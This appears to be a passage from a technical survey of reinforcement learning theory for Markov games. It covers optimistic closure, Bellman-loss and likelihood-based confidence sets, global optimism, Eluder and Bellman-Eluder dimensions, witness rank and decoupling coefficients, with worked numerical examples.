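Here $L$ measures how sensitive the risk adjustment is to errors, $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any player has, and $\eta$ is larger for players whose choices concentrate more on the actions they value most. A smaller $\eta$ makes the policies more stable but the bound worse. The other term comes from errors in estimating risk and in solving each stage game. It grows linearly in $K$, so the average regret tends to zero only if the algorithm reduces these errors over time. In experiments on coordination games, RQRE-OVI performed competitively when its players trained together and was more robust than Nash-based methods when they played with unfamiliar partners.

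### Optimistic closure

Everything so far has relied on tables or on linear transitions. With a general function class, a bonus at every state and joint action causes trouble, because adding it takes the estimate out of the class. The learner then has to plan with the inflated estimate and fit the result by regression one step earlier. Optimistic closure is the requirement that an estimate plus its bonus, after planning, still leads to functions that the class can represent. *The Power of Exploiter* states it for a game with one step. If $\mathcal C$ is the set of candidates that the data have not ruled out, the pointwise maximum

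$$\overline f(s,a,b)=\max_{f\in\mathcal C}f(s,a,b)$$

must itself belong to the class, and so must the pointwise minimum.

Tables meet the requirement because they can represent any function. Linear games also meet it, because the regression only has to represent $r_h+P_h\overline V_{h+1}$, which is linear in the features for any $\overline V_{h+1}$, even though the square root in the bonus is not. The robust games of Zheng and Lin have the same property by design. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, note that this property is stronger than completeness, which concerns only functions that are already candidates.

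A class can be complete and still fail optimistic closure. Suppose that exactly one of 100 states at the last step holds a prize of 1, and that candidate $f_i$ equals 1 in state $i$ and 0 in the others. One step earlier, the class contains the probability of moving to state $i$ for each $i$, so it contains the Bellman image of every candidate. Before the learner has seen any of the last-step states, the pointwise maximum of the candidates equals 1 in all of them. This function is not in the class, and neither is its Bellman image, which equals 1 everywhere. The learner could add all the pointwise maxima, but there are $2^{100}-1$ of them. The logarithm of the number of last-step candidates would rise from 4.6 to 69 and would grow in proportion to the number of states, as it does for a table.

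One might hope to drop the pointwise maximum and use actual candidates as the upper and lower estimates. For the regret argument to go through, the learner would need candidates $f,g\in\mathcal C$ and policies $\mu,\nu$ such that, at every state,

$$\mathbb E_{\mu\times\nu}[f]\ge\max_{f'\in\mathcal C,\;\mu'}\mathbb E_{\mu'\times\nu}[f'],\qquad \mathbb E_{\mu\times\nu}[g]\le\min_{g'\in\mathcal C,\;\nu'}\mathbb E_{\mu\times\nu'}[g'].$$

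*The Power of Exploiter* shows in its appendix that there may be no solution even with a single state. The game is rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. The confidence set contains the true payoff matrix and six others, each of which exaggerates one win or one loss by 0.1. Whatever the min-player does, the max-player can pair an action with the candidate that exaggerates that action's win. A mixture of actions does worse, because each candidate exaggerates only one win. The max-player must therefore play a single action, and so must the min-player by the same argument. But in rock-paper-scissors no two single actions are best responses to each other.

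Optimistic closure removes this difficulty, because the pointwise maximum overestimates the value of all three wins at once, which makes uniform play an equilibrium. The example rules out only independent policies. If a mediator draws (rock, scissors), (scissors, rock) and (paper, paper) with probability 1/3 each, suitable candidates satisfy both inequalities for the correlated policy. But correlation does not help with the hidden prize, because no single candidate is the highest at all 100 states.

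Global optimism avoids the closure requirement by choosing the candidate with the highest value at the initial state alone. But it gives up the bounds at every other state, which made a CCE safe to play. Huang and colleagues explain that the estimates are then optimistic only along the paths the players follow, and planning with a CCE can make the regret diverge. Self-play with general classes therefore needs another way to choose the second player's policy, such as using an exploiter.

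## Building confidence sets for general function classes

With a general function class, the learner has no formula for how uncertain its estimate is at a given state and joint action, so it cannot compute an exploration bonus. Instead, it can test every candidate in the class against the data and form the confidence set from those that pass. The test should keep the true function with high probability and remove candidates that are clearly wrong about the states already visited. For value functions, the natural quantity to test is the Bellman residual $f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$, which is zero at every step only for $Q^\star$. In this section, the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so all values lie between 0 and 1.

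### The squared Bellman loss and its bias

Let $\mathcal D_h$ contain the transitions $(s,a,b,r,s')$ that the learner has seen at step $h$. For a prediction $g$ at step $h$ and a candidate's values at step $h+1$, the squared Bellman loss is

$$\mathcal L_h(g,f_{h+1})=\sum_{(s,a,b,r,s')\in\mathcal D_h}\big[g(s,a,b)-r-V_{f,h+1}(s')\big]^2.$$

The learner could try to test $f$ by setting $g=f_h$ and checking whether the loss is small. But the expected loss of one sample is

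$$\big(f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}\big)^2(s,a,b)+\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big[V_{f,h+1}(s')\big].$$

The learner wants the first term. The variance comes from the random next state, and it does not average out as data accumulate.

Suppose that the reward is 0 and the next value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The correct prediction is 0.5, and its expected loss of 0.25 is all variance. The wrong prediction 0.7 has an expected loss of $0.04+0.25=0.29$.

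No single allowance for variance works for every candidate, because the variance depends on the candidate's next-step values. Suppose the two possible next states end the game, with rewards of 0 and 1. A wrong candidate values them at 0.25 and 0.75 and predicts 0.5 one step earlier. Its expected loss is 0.0625 at each step, for a total of 0.125. The true value function has an expected loss of 0.25 at the earlier step and 0 at the last. Minimising the raw loss would therefore select the wrong candidate, whose loss is lower because it understates the difference in value between the next states.

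A second, independent next state drawn from the same state and joint action would solve the problem, because the product of the two prediction errors averages to the squared residual. A simulator can supply this second sample, but a player sees only one next state during a game. Huang and colleagues call this the double-sample issue.

### Subtracting the best fit

The learner can remove the variance by comparing $f_h$ with the best prediction of the same targets from the auxiliary class $\mathcal G_h$. The difference between the two losses is the candidate's excess at step $h$:

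$$\Delta_h(f)=\mathcal L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})-\min_{g\in\mathcal G_h}\mathcal L_h(g,f_{h+1}).$$

The confidence set $\mathcal C$ contains the candidates whose excess is at most a threshold $\beta$ at every step.

Both losses use the targets $r+V_{f,h+1}(s')$, so the variance appears in both and cancels. In the example, the excess per sample is 0 for the prediction 0.5 and 0.04 for 0.7. With a threshold of $\beta=10$, eliminating the candidate that predicts 0.7 takes about 250 samples. Eliminating one that predicts 0.55 takes about 4,000, because its excess is only 0.0025 per sample. The candidate that values the last states at 0.25 and 0.75 has no excess at the earlier step because its prediction there is consistent with its own next-step values. Its excess at the last step is 0.0625 per sample.

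These sample counts are averages. For the prediction 0.7, a sample adds 0.24 to the excess when the next value is 0 and subtracts 0.16 when it is 1. After 250 samples the total is typically within about 3 of the threshold, above or below, and after 500 it exceeds the threshold with probability about 99%. The corrected loss, which Huang and colleagues describe as unbiased, is exactly unbiased only when the comparison is with $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ itself. The best fit in $\mathcal G_h$ also fits some of the noise, which raises every candidate's excess a little, and $\beta$ has to allow for that.

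The method comes from GOLF ("Global Optimism based on Local Fitting"), a single-learner algorithm introduced in *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021). GOLF builds on fitted Q-iteration, which replaces $f_h$ with the function that best fits the targets from $f_{h+1}$. GOLF instead keeps every candidate whose loss is within $\beta$ of the lowest loss. *The Power of Exploiter* adapts this test to zero-sum games by replacing the maximum over the learner's actions in the target with the value of the matrix game at $s'$. To evaluate a fixed max-player policy $\mu$, it uses $V_{f,h+1}^{\mu}(s')$ in the target instead.

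### Setting the threshold

GOLF sets

$$\beta=c\,\log\frac{\mathcal N\,KH}{\delta},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of $\mathcal F\cup\mathcal G$ at scale $1/K$, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $c$ is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The logarithm arises because the error bounds must hold for all functions, steps and episodes at once. With a million functions, 10,000 episodes, 10 steps and $\delta=0.01$, it is about 30. Squaring the number of functions, to a trillion, raises it only to about 44.

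It may seem surprising that $\beta$ does not have to grow like $\sqrt K$, as the sum of $K$ independent errors would. It can stay small because the noise in the excess shrinks with the residual. If the target $y$ has mean $m$, a prediction $g$ has an excess of

$$(g-y)^2-(m-y)^2=(g-m)(g+m-2y)$$

on that sample, which is close to zero whenever $g$ is close to $m$. Jin and colleagues show that the variance of the excess is at most 36 times its mean. Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound that takes the variance into account, then implies that a total excess with mean $S$ strays from it by at most order $\sqrt{S\ell}+\ell$, where $\ell$ is the logarithm in the formula for $\beta$. A threshold of order $\sqrt K$ would be costly, because GOLF's regret bound is proportional to $\sqrt{K\beta}$ and would grow like $K^{3/4}$.

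If the classes fit the game only up to errors $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}$, *The Power of Exploiter* adds a multiple of $K(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}^2+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}^2)$ to $\beta$. The learner needs this allowance because a small systematic error in the best candidate adds to its excess loss in every episode. The regret bound then contains a term linear in $K$, so accuracy levels off as $K$ grows.

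### Why the truth survives, and where completeness enters

The targets that $Q^\star$ sets at step $h$ have mean $Q_h^\star$, because $Q_h^\star=\mathcal T_hQ_{h+1}^\star$. Take any other prediction $g\in\mathcal G_h$, and let $S$ be the sum of $(g-Q_h^\star)^2$ over the data. With high probability,

$$\mathcal L_h(g,Q_{h+1}^\star)-\mathcal L_h(Q_h^\star,Q_{h+1}^\star)\;\ge\;S-c_1\sqrt{S\ell}-c_1\ell\;\ge\;-c_2\,\ell$$

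for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The last step holds for every $S\ge0$, since $S-c_1\sqrt{S\ell}$ is never below $-c_1^2\ell/4$. No function in $\mathcal G_h$ can therefore fit the targets better than $Q_h^\star$ by more than a multiple of $\ell$, so $Q^\star$ stays in the confidence set if $c$ is large enough. This argument needs $\mathcal F$ to contain $Q^\star$, but it does not use completeness. A smaller $\mathcal G$ even makes the test easier to pass.

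The learner needs completeness to conclude that the other survivors have small residuals. For any $f$ in the confidence set,

$$\mathcal L_h(f_h,f_{h+1})-\mathcal L_h(\mathcal T_hf_{h+1},f_{h+1})\;\le\;\Delta_h(f)\;\le\;\beta.$$

The first inequality holds because $\mathcal G_h$ contains $\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ by completeness. The mean of the left-hand side is the sum of squared residuals, so that sum is at most of order $\beta$ by the same concentration argument.

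If $\mathcal G_h$ does not contain the Bellman image, a wrong candidate can stay in the confidence set however many samples the learner collects. In the example, suppose that $\mathcal G_h$ contains no prediction closer to 0.5 than 0.7. The candidate that predicts 0.7 then has no excess, so it is never removed. The true function also stays in the set, so the learner's estimate remains optimistic, but the learner may keep following the wrong candidate.

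An older algorithm, OLIVE, avoids the completeness assumption by averaging the residuals instead of squaring them. The average needs no correction because the noise in the next state has mean zero. But positive and negative errors can cancel, so a small average under one policy does not imply small residuals at the states it visits. OLIVE therefore runs each chosen policy for a batch of episodes and removes the candidates whose average residual under that policy is too large. Jin and colleagues prove that OLIVE needs about $H^3d^2\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and GOLF about $H^2d\log\mathcal N/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is an Eluder-type dimension of the class. With $H=10$ and $d=20$, OLIVE needs 200 times as many episodes as GOLF. OLIVE also has no sublinear regret guarantee.

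### Testing models by likelihood

When the candidates are transition models, the learner can score each model by the probability it assigns to the observed transitions. Let $\mathcal M$ be the model class and $P^M$ the kernel of model $M$. The confidence set keeps every model whose log-likelihood is close to the best:

$$\mathcal C=\Big\{M\in\mathcal M:\ \sum\log P_h^{M}(s'\mid s,a,b)\ \ge\ \max_{M'\in\mathcal M}\sum\log P_h^{M'}(s'\mid s,a,b)-\beta\Big\},$$

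where the sums run over all past transitions. With $\beta=0$ only the maximum-likelihood models remain.

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) uses this construction for a single learner who does not see the state directly. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) extends it to a broader family of such problems, and *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) adapts it to quantum systems. The probability of an episode also depends on the players' policies, but *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) points out that the policy factors are the same for every model and cancel. A learner can therefore apply the test without knowing its opponent's policy.

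The proof that the true model survives is short, and *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) sets it out step by step. For a fixed wrong model, take the ratio of its likelihood to that of the truth. This ratio has mean 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $K|\mathcal M|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/(K|\mathcal M|)$. Adding up over all models and episodes, the probability that any model ever beats the truth by this factor is at most $\delta$. It is therefore enough to set

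$$\beta=\log\frac{K|\mathcal M|}{\delta}.$$

For a million models, 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.01$, this threshold is 27.6. Suppose a model gives probability 0.7 to one of two next states, when the true probability is 0.5. Its log-likelihood falls behind the true model's by 0.087 per visit on average, so the learner eliminates it after about 320 visits. If the rewards are unknown too, the learner can subtract each model's squared reward errors from its log-likelihood, as *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022) does.

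The likelihood test does not need completeness, because all models predict the same thing, the observed next state. A value function sets its own target, so the learner needs a separate class to find out how well anyone could predict that target. Among models, the truth has the highest expected score, and realizability puts it in the class. A model that predicts next states well also has small Bellman residuals. If $Q^M$ and $V^M$ are the equilibrium values that the learner computes in model $M$, and the rewards are known, then

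$$Q_h^M-r_h-P_hV_{h+1}^M=\big(P_h^M-P_h\big)V_{h+1}^M.$$

The residual is thus at most the total variation distance between the predicted and the true distribution of the next state.

### Testing models by misfit

A model that is right about the rules of the game but wrong about the colour of the background still loses likelihood. Huang and colleagues use a more selective test, witnessed model misfit, which they adapt from work on single learners. The learner receives a class $\mathcal W$ of test functions $w(s,a,b,r,s')$ and computes

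$$\widehat{\mathcal E}(M)=\sup_{w\in\mathcal W}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb E_{(r,s')\sim M}\big[w(s_i,a_i,b_i,r,s')\big]-w(s_i,a_i,b_i,r_i,s_i')\Big)$$

from a batch of $n$ transitions. It discards the models whose misfit exceeds a threshold. If $w$ equals 1 at one of the two next states in the example and 0 at the other, the model that says 0.7 instead of 0.5 has a misfit of about 0.2. Errors about the background do not matter if no test function depends on the background.

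The true model passes because its predictions match the data on average for every test function. To remove bad models, the test needs a class $\mathcal W$ in which a model's misfit is always at least as large as its average Bellman error. This condition has the same role as completeness for value functions, but it is easier to meet because the learner can build the test functions from the models. Each of these functions is the reward plus the value at $s'$ under one candidate model when the players follow policies derived from two others. There are at most $|\mathcal M|^3$ such functions per step, so $\log |\mathcal W|$ is only about three times $\log |\mathcal M|$. Like OLIVE, the misfit test averages signed errors and needs a fresh batch of episodes for each pair of policies it examines. The number of batches depends on the witness rank, a measure of the model class's complexity.

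### Global optimism

Once it has a confidence set, the learner still has to choose a candidate to act on. GOLF and its successors for games choose the one with the highest value at the initial state,

$$f^k=\arg\max_{f\in\mathcal C}V_{f,1}(s_1),$$

and play the policy that this candidate recommends. Since the truth is in the set, $V_{f^k,1}(s_1)$ is at least $V_1^\star(s_1)$. For a single learner, unrolling the estimate along the path played then gives

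$$\sum_k\big[V_1^\star-V_1^{\pi^k}\big](s_1)\le\sum_k\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^k}\big[(f_h^k-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}^k)(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The algorithm uses no bonus, and the proof uses optimism only at $s_1$. The test guarantees that $f^k$ has small residuals on past data, and the Eluder-type dimension limits how often those residuals can be large on a new episode.

Besides avoiding optimistic closure, global optimism gives better bounds for linear features. A linear bonus contains a $d\times d$ matrix, so the inflated estimates have about $d^2$ free parameters, where the original class has $d$. An error bound that holds for all these estimates needs a threshold of order $d^2$ instead of $d$. The regret is proportional to the square root of the threshold, so global optimism reduces it by a factor of $\sqrt d$, as Huang and colleagues note in comparing their bound with the one for OMNI-VI. In *The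 Power of Exploiter*, the number of episodes is proportional to $d^2$ instead of $d^3$. The result also covers any complete linear class, whether or not the transitions are linear. However, no computationally efficient method is known for finding the best candidate in a general confidence set.

The estimate is guaranteed to be optimistic only at the initial state, but this does little harm for a single learner. If $f^k$ undervalues a good action, the learner may ignore that action for a while, but the true value function stays in the set and keeps the highest initial estimate at or above $V_1^\star(s_1)$. The learner eliminates candidates that predict at least this value but whose policies achieve less.

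In a game, the error can persist. In the earlier example, top always gives the max-player 0.5, while bottom gives 1 against left and 0 against right. A candidate that is correct except for assigning 0.2 to (bottom, left) still has the right value, 0.5, and makes (top, left) an equilibrium. The players can then repeat (top, left) forever without observing anything that contradicts the candidate. A pointwise upper estimate for (bottom, left) would have stayed at or above 1, showing that the max-player might gain by switching to bottom.

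One remedy is to apply global optimism separately to each joint policy, as *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* does for deterministic policies. The estimates then also cover deviations, but the number of joint policies is very large. Two-player algorithms can avoid enumerating them by making a second optimistic choice on behalf of the opponent, which directs play towards the main player's possible weaknesses.

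## Measuring how long a function class can keep surprising the learner

Regret depends on the chosen candidate's Bellman residuals in the next episode, but a confidence set limits those residuals only on past data. Even if the function class is small, that data may contain no information about joint actions the players have not tried.

Suppose a game has one state, one step and a million joint actions. One candidate assigns a reward of 0 to every joint action, and each of the other million assigns 1 to a single joint action and 0 to the rest. The logarithm of the number of candidates is only 13.8, so in ordinary supervised learning, where old and new examples come from the same distribution, a few hundred examples would bring the average error down to a few per cent. But if the true reward is 0 everywhere, an optimistic learner can make a million mistakes. Each time, it picks a surviving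 candidate with a reward of 1 somewhere, tries that joint action, receives a reward of 0, and eliminates only that candidate.

There are infinitely many linear functions of two features, but two exact observations with linearly independent feature vectors determine such a function everywhere. A regret bound therefore needs a measure of how far small errors on old inputs limit errors on new ones, in addition to a measure of the class's size.

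### Independence and the Eluder dimension

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced such a measure, the Eluder dimension, in 2013. Let $\mathcal X$ be a set of inputs and $\mathcal G$ a class of error functions on it, such as the differences between pairs of candidates. An input $x$ is $\epsilon$-independent of earlier inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if some $g\in\mathcal G$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(x_i)^2}\le\epsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad|g(x)|>\epsilon.$$

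If $x$ is $\epsilon$-independent of the inputs seen so far, an error can be small on all of them and still be large at $x$. The Eluder dimension at scale $\epsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed $\epsilon'\ge\epsilon$, every input is $\epsilon'$-independent of the inputs before it. Shrinking $\epsilon$ allows more values of $\epsilon'$, so it never lowers the dimension.

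In the game with a million joint actions, each joint action is independent of all the others at every scale below 1, so the dimension is a million. It cannot be higher, because an input is never independent of a sequence that already contains it.

A player in a Markov game chooses a policy, which produces a distribution over states and joint actions. The distributional Eluder dimension, which comes from the single-learner work behind GOLF, therefore replaces each input $x_i$ with a distribution $\rho_i$, and $g(x_i)$ with the average $\mathbb E_{\rho_i}[g]$. The dimension $\dim_{\mathrm{DE}}(\mathcal G,\mathcal D,\epsilon)$ is the length of the longest independent sequence of distributions from a family $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ contains only distributions concentrated on a single input, and $\mathcal G$ contains the differences between candidates, this is the original Eluder dimension.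 *The Power of Exploiter* justifies the change on the grounds that, in a large state space, it is often easier to evaluate a function on average than at every point. For example, a robot's camera may record millions of different images of one room, but if every policy produces the same mix of images there, only the average error over the room matters.

### The counting lemma

Fix a step $h$. Let $g_k$ be the residual of the candidate chosen in episode $k$, and let $\rho_k$ be the distribution of states and joint actions that episode $k$'s policies produce at that step. The confidence set ensures, up to a constant factor, that

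$$\sum_{t<k}\big(\mathbb E_{\rho_t}[g_k]\big)^2\le\beta\qquad\text{for every }k.$$

Suppose also that $|g_k|\le C$, and let $d=\dim_{\mathrm{DE}}(\mathcal G,\mathcal D,\omega)$ for some small $\omega>0$. The counting lemma then bounds the errors on the new episodes:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\mathbb E_{\rho_k}[g_k]\big|\;\le\;2\sqrt{d\beta K}+dC+\omega K.$$

*The Power of Exploiter* takes this lemma from the single-learner theory, as do Huang and colleagues. The proof first bounds the number of episodes with error above a level $\epsilon\ge\omega$.

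Let $L=\lceil\beta/\epsilon^2\rceil$. We take the episodes with errors above $\epsilon$ in order and sort their distributions into $L$ groups, adding each distribution to a group whose members it is $\epsilon$-independent of, if one exists. Each group is a sequence of the kind that the dimension measures, so it holds at most $d$ distributions. If there were more than $Ld$ such episodes, then in some episode $k$ the distribution $\rho_k$ would be $\epsilon$-dependent on every group. Since $g_k$ has an error above $\epsilon$ at $\rho_k$, its squared errors would sum to more than $\epsilon^2$ on each group, and to more than $L\epsilon^2\ge\beta$ over all $L$ groups. This contradicts the bound on past errors, so at most $Ld\le d(\beta/\epsilon^2+1)$ episodes have errors above $\epsilon$.

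Now rank the errors from largest to smallest. By this count, the $j$-th largest is at most

$$\max\Big\{\omega,\ \sqrt{\frac{d\beta}{j-d}}\Big\}\qquad\text{for }j>d.$$

Bounding the first $d$ errors by $C$ and adding up the rest gives the lemma, since $\sum_{i\le K}1/\sqrt i\le2\sqrt K$.

With $d=20$ and $\beta=30$, at most 2,420 episodes can have errors above 0.5, and at most 60,020 can have errors above 0.1. The total error is at most about 4,900 over 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.49 per episode, and about 49,000 over a million episodes, an average of 0.049. Regret theorems usually set $\omega=1/K$, which makes the last term 1. Summing over the $H$ steps gives a self-play regret bound of order $H\sqrt{d\beta K}$.

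### Two linear features, worked through

For linear classes, the ellipsoid potential argument bounds the dimension. Suppose the errors have the form $g_\theta(x)=\phi(x)^\top\theta$, with two features, $\|\phi(x)\|\le1$ and $\|\theta\|\le R$. Bellman residuals have this form when the linear class is complete, because $f_h$ and its Bellman image are then both linear, so their difference is too.

Let $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ be the features of a sequence in which every input is $\epsilon$-independent of the earlier ones, and set

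$$\Lambda_i=\frac{\epsilon^2}{R^2}I+\sum_{j<i}\phi_j\phi_j^\top.$$

Every $\theta$ with small errors on the first $i-1$ inputs lies in the ellipse $\theta^\top\Lambda_i\theta\le2\epsilon^2$. By independence, some $\theta_i$ in this ellipse has $|\phi_i^\top\theta_i|>\epsilon$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\epsilon^2<(\phi_i^\top\theta_i)^2\le\big(\phi_i^\top\Lambda_i^{-1}\phi_i\big)\big(\theta_i^\top\Lambda_i\theta_i\big)\le2\epsilon^2\,\phi_i^\top\Lambda_i^{-1}\phi_i,$$

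so $\phi_i^\top\Lambda_i^{-1}\phi_i>\tfrac12$. The square root of this quantity is the linear exploration bonus, up to its scale factor, so an independent input is one where the bonus would be large.

Adding $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ to $\Lambda_i$ multiplies the determinant by $1+\phi_i^\top\Lambda_i^{-1}\phi_i$, which is more than $3/2$. The area of the ellipse is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det\Lambda_i}$, so every independent input reduces it by at least 18%. But features of length at most 1 cannot keep raising the determinant at this rate. After $m$ inputs the trace is at most $2\epsilon^2/R^2+m$, and the determinant of a $2\times2$ matrix of this kind is at most the square of half its trace. Comparing the two bounds,

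$$\Big(\frac32\Big)^{m}<\Big(1+\frac{mR^2}{2\epsilon^2}\Big)^{2}.$$

The left side of the inequality grows exponentially and the right side only quadratically. With $R=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the inequality fails for all $m\ge 38$, so the dimension is at most 37. With $\epsilon=0.01$, it is at most 62. For $d$ features, the same argument gives a bound of order $d\log(1+R/\epsilon)$.

The dimension is greater than 2, even though two weights determine the function. A sequence that starts with the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ stops there, because any $\theta$ with small errors on both has length at most $\epsilon$. A longer sequence starts with short features, which reveal little about $\theta$, and gradually lengthens them. With $R=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, features along one axis with squared lengths just above 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 form an independent sequence, because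 each squared length exceeds the sum of the earlier ones. Doing the same along the other axis gives 16 inputs in all, so the dimension is between 16 and 37.

### Which residuals a game has to count

A single learner needs to control only the residuals $f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ of its Bellman operator. In self-play, the algorithm must also estimate how well an opponent could do against the max-player's current policy. The multi-agent Bellman-Eluder dimension of *The Power of Exploiter* therefore uses the class

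$$\mathcal H_h=\big\{f_h-\mathcal T_h^{\mu_g}f_{h+1}:\ f,g\in\mathcal F\big\},$$

which contains the residual of every candidate under every max-player policy that some candidate recommends. Taking $g=f$ gives the Nash residual, because $\mu_f$ is the max-min policy for $f$. One dimension thus covers both the main player and the exploiter.

At each step, the definition considers two families of distributions and uses the one that gives the smaller dimension. One family contains the point masses on single triples $(s,a,b)$. The other contains the distributions that arise when the max-player follows some $\mu_f$ and the min-player plays the best reply to $\mu_f$ according to some candidate $g$. The Bellman-Eluder dimension is the largest of these per-step dimensions over the $H$ steps.

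The online Bellman-Eluder dimension applies when the learner does not control its opponent. The learner then only needs to estimate the value of the game, so the Nash residuals $f_h-\mathcal T_hf_{h+1}$ are enough. But the learner cannot limit the distributions that arise, because the opponent helps choose them, so the definition allows only point masses. The Minimax Eluder dimension of Huang and colleagues is the same quantity under another name. The online dimension involves fewer residuals than the self-play dimension, but it is not always smaller, because the self-play definition also allows another family of distributions.

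For self-play, Huang and colleagues define a variant in which the learner also receives a class $\Pi$ of policies, and they include the residuals $f_h-\mathcal T_h^\mu f_{h+1}$ for every $\mu\in\Pi$. Games with $n$ players and general rewards have no single optimality operator, so Nuoya Xiong and colleagues include the residuals for every pure joint policy and take the largest dimension over the players. If the classes are complete, the Bellman image of a candidate lies in the same class, so every residual is a difference between two members. Their dimension is therefore at most the largest ordinary Eluder dimension of any player's class at any step.

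*The Power of Exploiter* also defines a V-type dimension, which first averages each residual over the actions that candidate policies would take. The result is a function of the state alone, which can greatly reduce the dimension. But the data must cover actions that the current policies may not choose, so the algorithm plays uniformly random actions at the step it is testing, and its episode bound grows by a factor of $AB$. The V-type dimension has no online version because a learner cannot make its opponent play at random.

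### Witness rank for models

Witness rank measures how many different ways the models in a class can be wrong. For a fixed step, the witnessed misfits form a table. Each row corresponds to a pair of models $(M_1,M_2)$, where the max-player follows the equilibrium policy of $M_1$ and the min-player plays the best response to it in $M_2$. Each column corresponds to a model $M$, and the entry $\mathcal E(M_1,M_2,M)$ is the misfit of $M$ on the states and actions that those policies produce. A second table, with the same rows and columns, contains the average Bellman errors $L(M_1,M_2,M)$.

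Huang and colleagues define the witness rank as the smallest rank of any table $A$ that satisfies

$$\kappa\,|L(M_1,M_2,M)|\le A\big((M_1,M_2),M\big)\le\mathcal E(M_1,M_2,M)$$

for a chosen $\kappa\in(0,1]$, with a limit on the size of its factors. If the rank is $W$, every entry of $A$ is an inner product between a vector of $W$ numbers for the pair $(M_1,M_2)$ and another for $M$. The policies therefore affect the test only through $W$ numbers, however many models there are. With the candidate's own value function as the test function, the witness rank reduces to the Bellman rank, an older measure for single learners.

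The volume of an ellipsoid again bounds the number of rounds. Until the algorithm finishes, one of its current models has a large inner product with the vector for the policies just played. The misfit test keeps only models for which this inner product is small. The smallest origin-centred ellipsoid containing the surviving models' vectors then loses at least two-fifths of its volume. Shrinking all $W$ axes by a factor of 1,000 takes at most about $13.5\,W$ rounds. Over all $H$ steps, the number of rounds is of order $HW$ times a logarithmic factor.

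### Decoupling coefficients

The counting lemma needs a fixed limit $\beta$ on past errors, which a confidence set provides. Posterior sampling and reward-biased methods don't keep a confidence set, so comparing total prediction error directly with total training error is more convenient. A decoupling coefficient is the constant that makes this comparison hold. Two papers, with different lead authors named Xiong, define such a coefficient for Markov games.

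Wei Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, treat two players. In episode $k$, one candidate determines the max-player's policy $\mu^k$, and a second candidate $u^k$ determines the min-player's reply to it. Write $\pi^k$ for the resulting pair of policies and $\delta_h^k=u_h^k-\mathcal T_h^{\mu^k}u_{h+1}^k$ for the residual of the second candidate. For a given weight $\lambda>0$, the coefficient is the smallest integer $D$ such that every sequence of candidates satisfies

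$$\underbrace{\sum_{k,h}\mathbb E_{\pi^k}[\delta_h^k]}_{\text{prediction error}}\;\le\;\lambda\underbrace{\sum_{k,h}\sum_{t<k}\big(\mathbb E_{\pi^t}[\delta_h^k]\big)^2}_{\text{training error}}+\frac{D}{4\lambda}.$$

If the training error adds up to $T$, the best weight is $\lambda=\sqrt{D/(4T)}$, and the prediction error is at most $\sqrt{DT}$. With a confidence set, $T$ is at most of order $HK\beta$. If $D$ is about $dH$, the bound is of order $H\sqrt{d\beta K}$, as in the counting lemma.

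The general-sum coefficient of Nuoya Xiong and colleagues (2023) bounds how far candidates overestimate player $i$'s value at the start of the game. After replacing their weight by its inverse to match the formula above, their inequality is

$$\sum_{k}\Big(V_{i,f^k}^{\pi^k}-V_i^{\pi^k}\Big)\;\le\;\lambda\sum_k\sum_{t<k}\ell_i^{\,t}(f^k,\pi^k)+\frac D\lambda+6DH.$$

Here $V_{i,f^k}^{\pi^k}$ is the value that candidate $f^k$ assigns to the joint policy $\pi^k$. For value functions, $\ell_i^{\,t}$ is the average squared Bellman residual under the policy of episode $t$, summed over the steps. For models, it is the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

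The two definitions differ mainly in their policies. In the zero-sum version, the candidates determine both policies. In the general-sum version, the inequality must hold for every player and for any sequence of pure joint policies, even one unrelated to the candidates. Nuoya Xiong and colleagues need this stronger requirement because a candidate value function does not determine an equilibrium when rewards are general. Their constant must also work for every $\lambda$ at once. The numerical factors differ too, so values of the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

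Both papers prove that games with small values of the older measures have small decoupling coefficients. If the Bellman-Eluder dimension at scale $1/K$, for the distributions that candidate policies produce, is $d$, then the zero-sum coefficient is at most $(1+\log K+8\lambda)\,dH$. The factor $H$ appears because the coefficient sums errors over steps, whereas the dimension takes the largest value at any step. Wei Xiong and colleagues point out that summing can be an advantage if the class is complicated at some steps and simple at others.

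The next table gives bounds on the general-sum coefficient from Nuoya Xiong and colleagues, assuming a total reward of at most 1. The bounds omit constants, and all but the first also omit logarithms.

| Property of the game and class | Decoupling coefficient |
|---|---|
| Multi-agent Bellman-Eluder dimension $d$ at scale $1/K$ | $dH\log K$ |
| Bilinear class with information gain $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
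| Multi-agent witness rank $d$ | $dH/\kappa^2$ |
| Linear mixture of $d$ known transition features | $dH$ |

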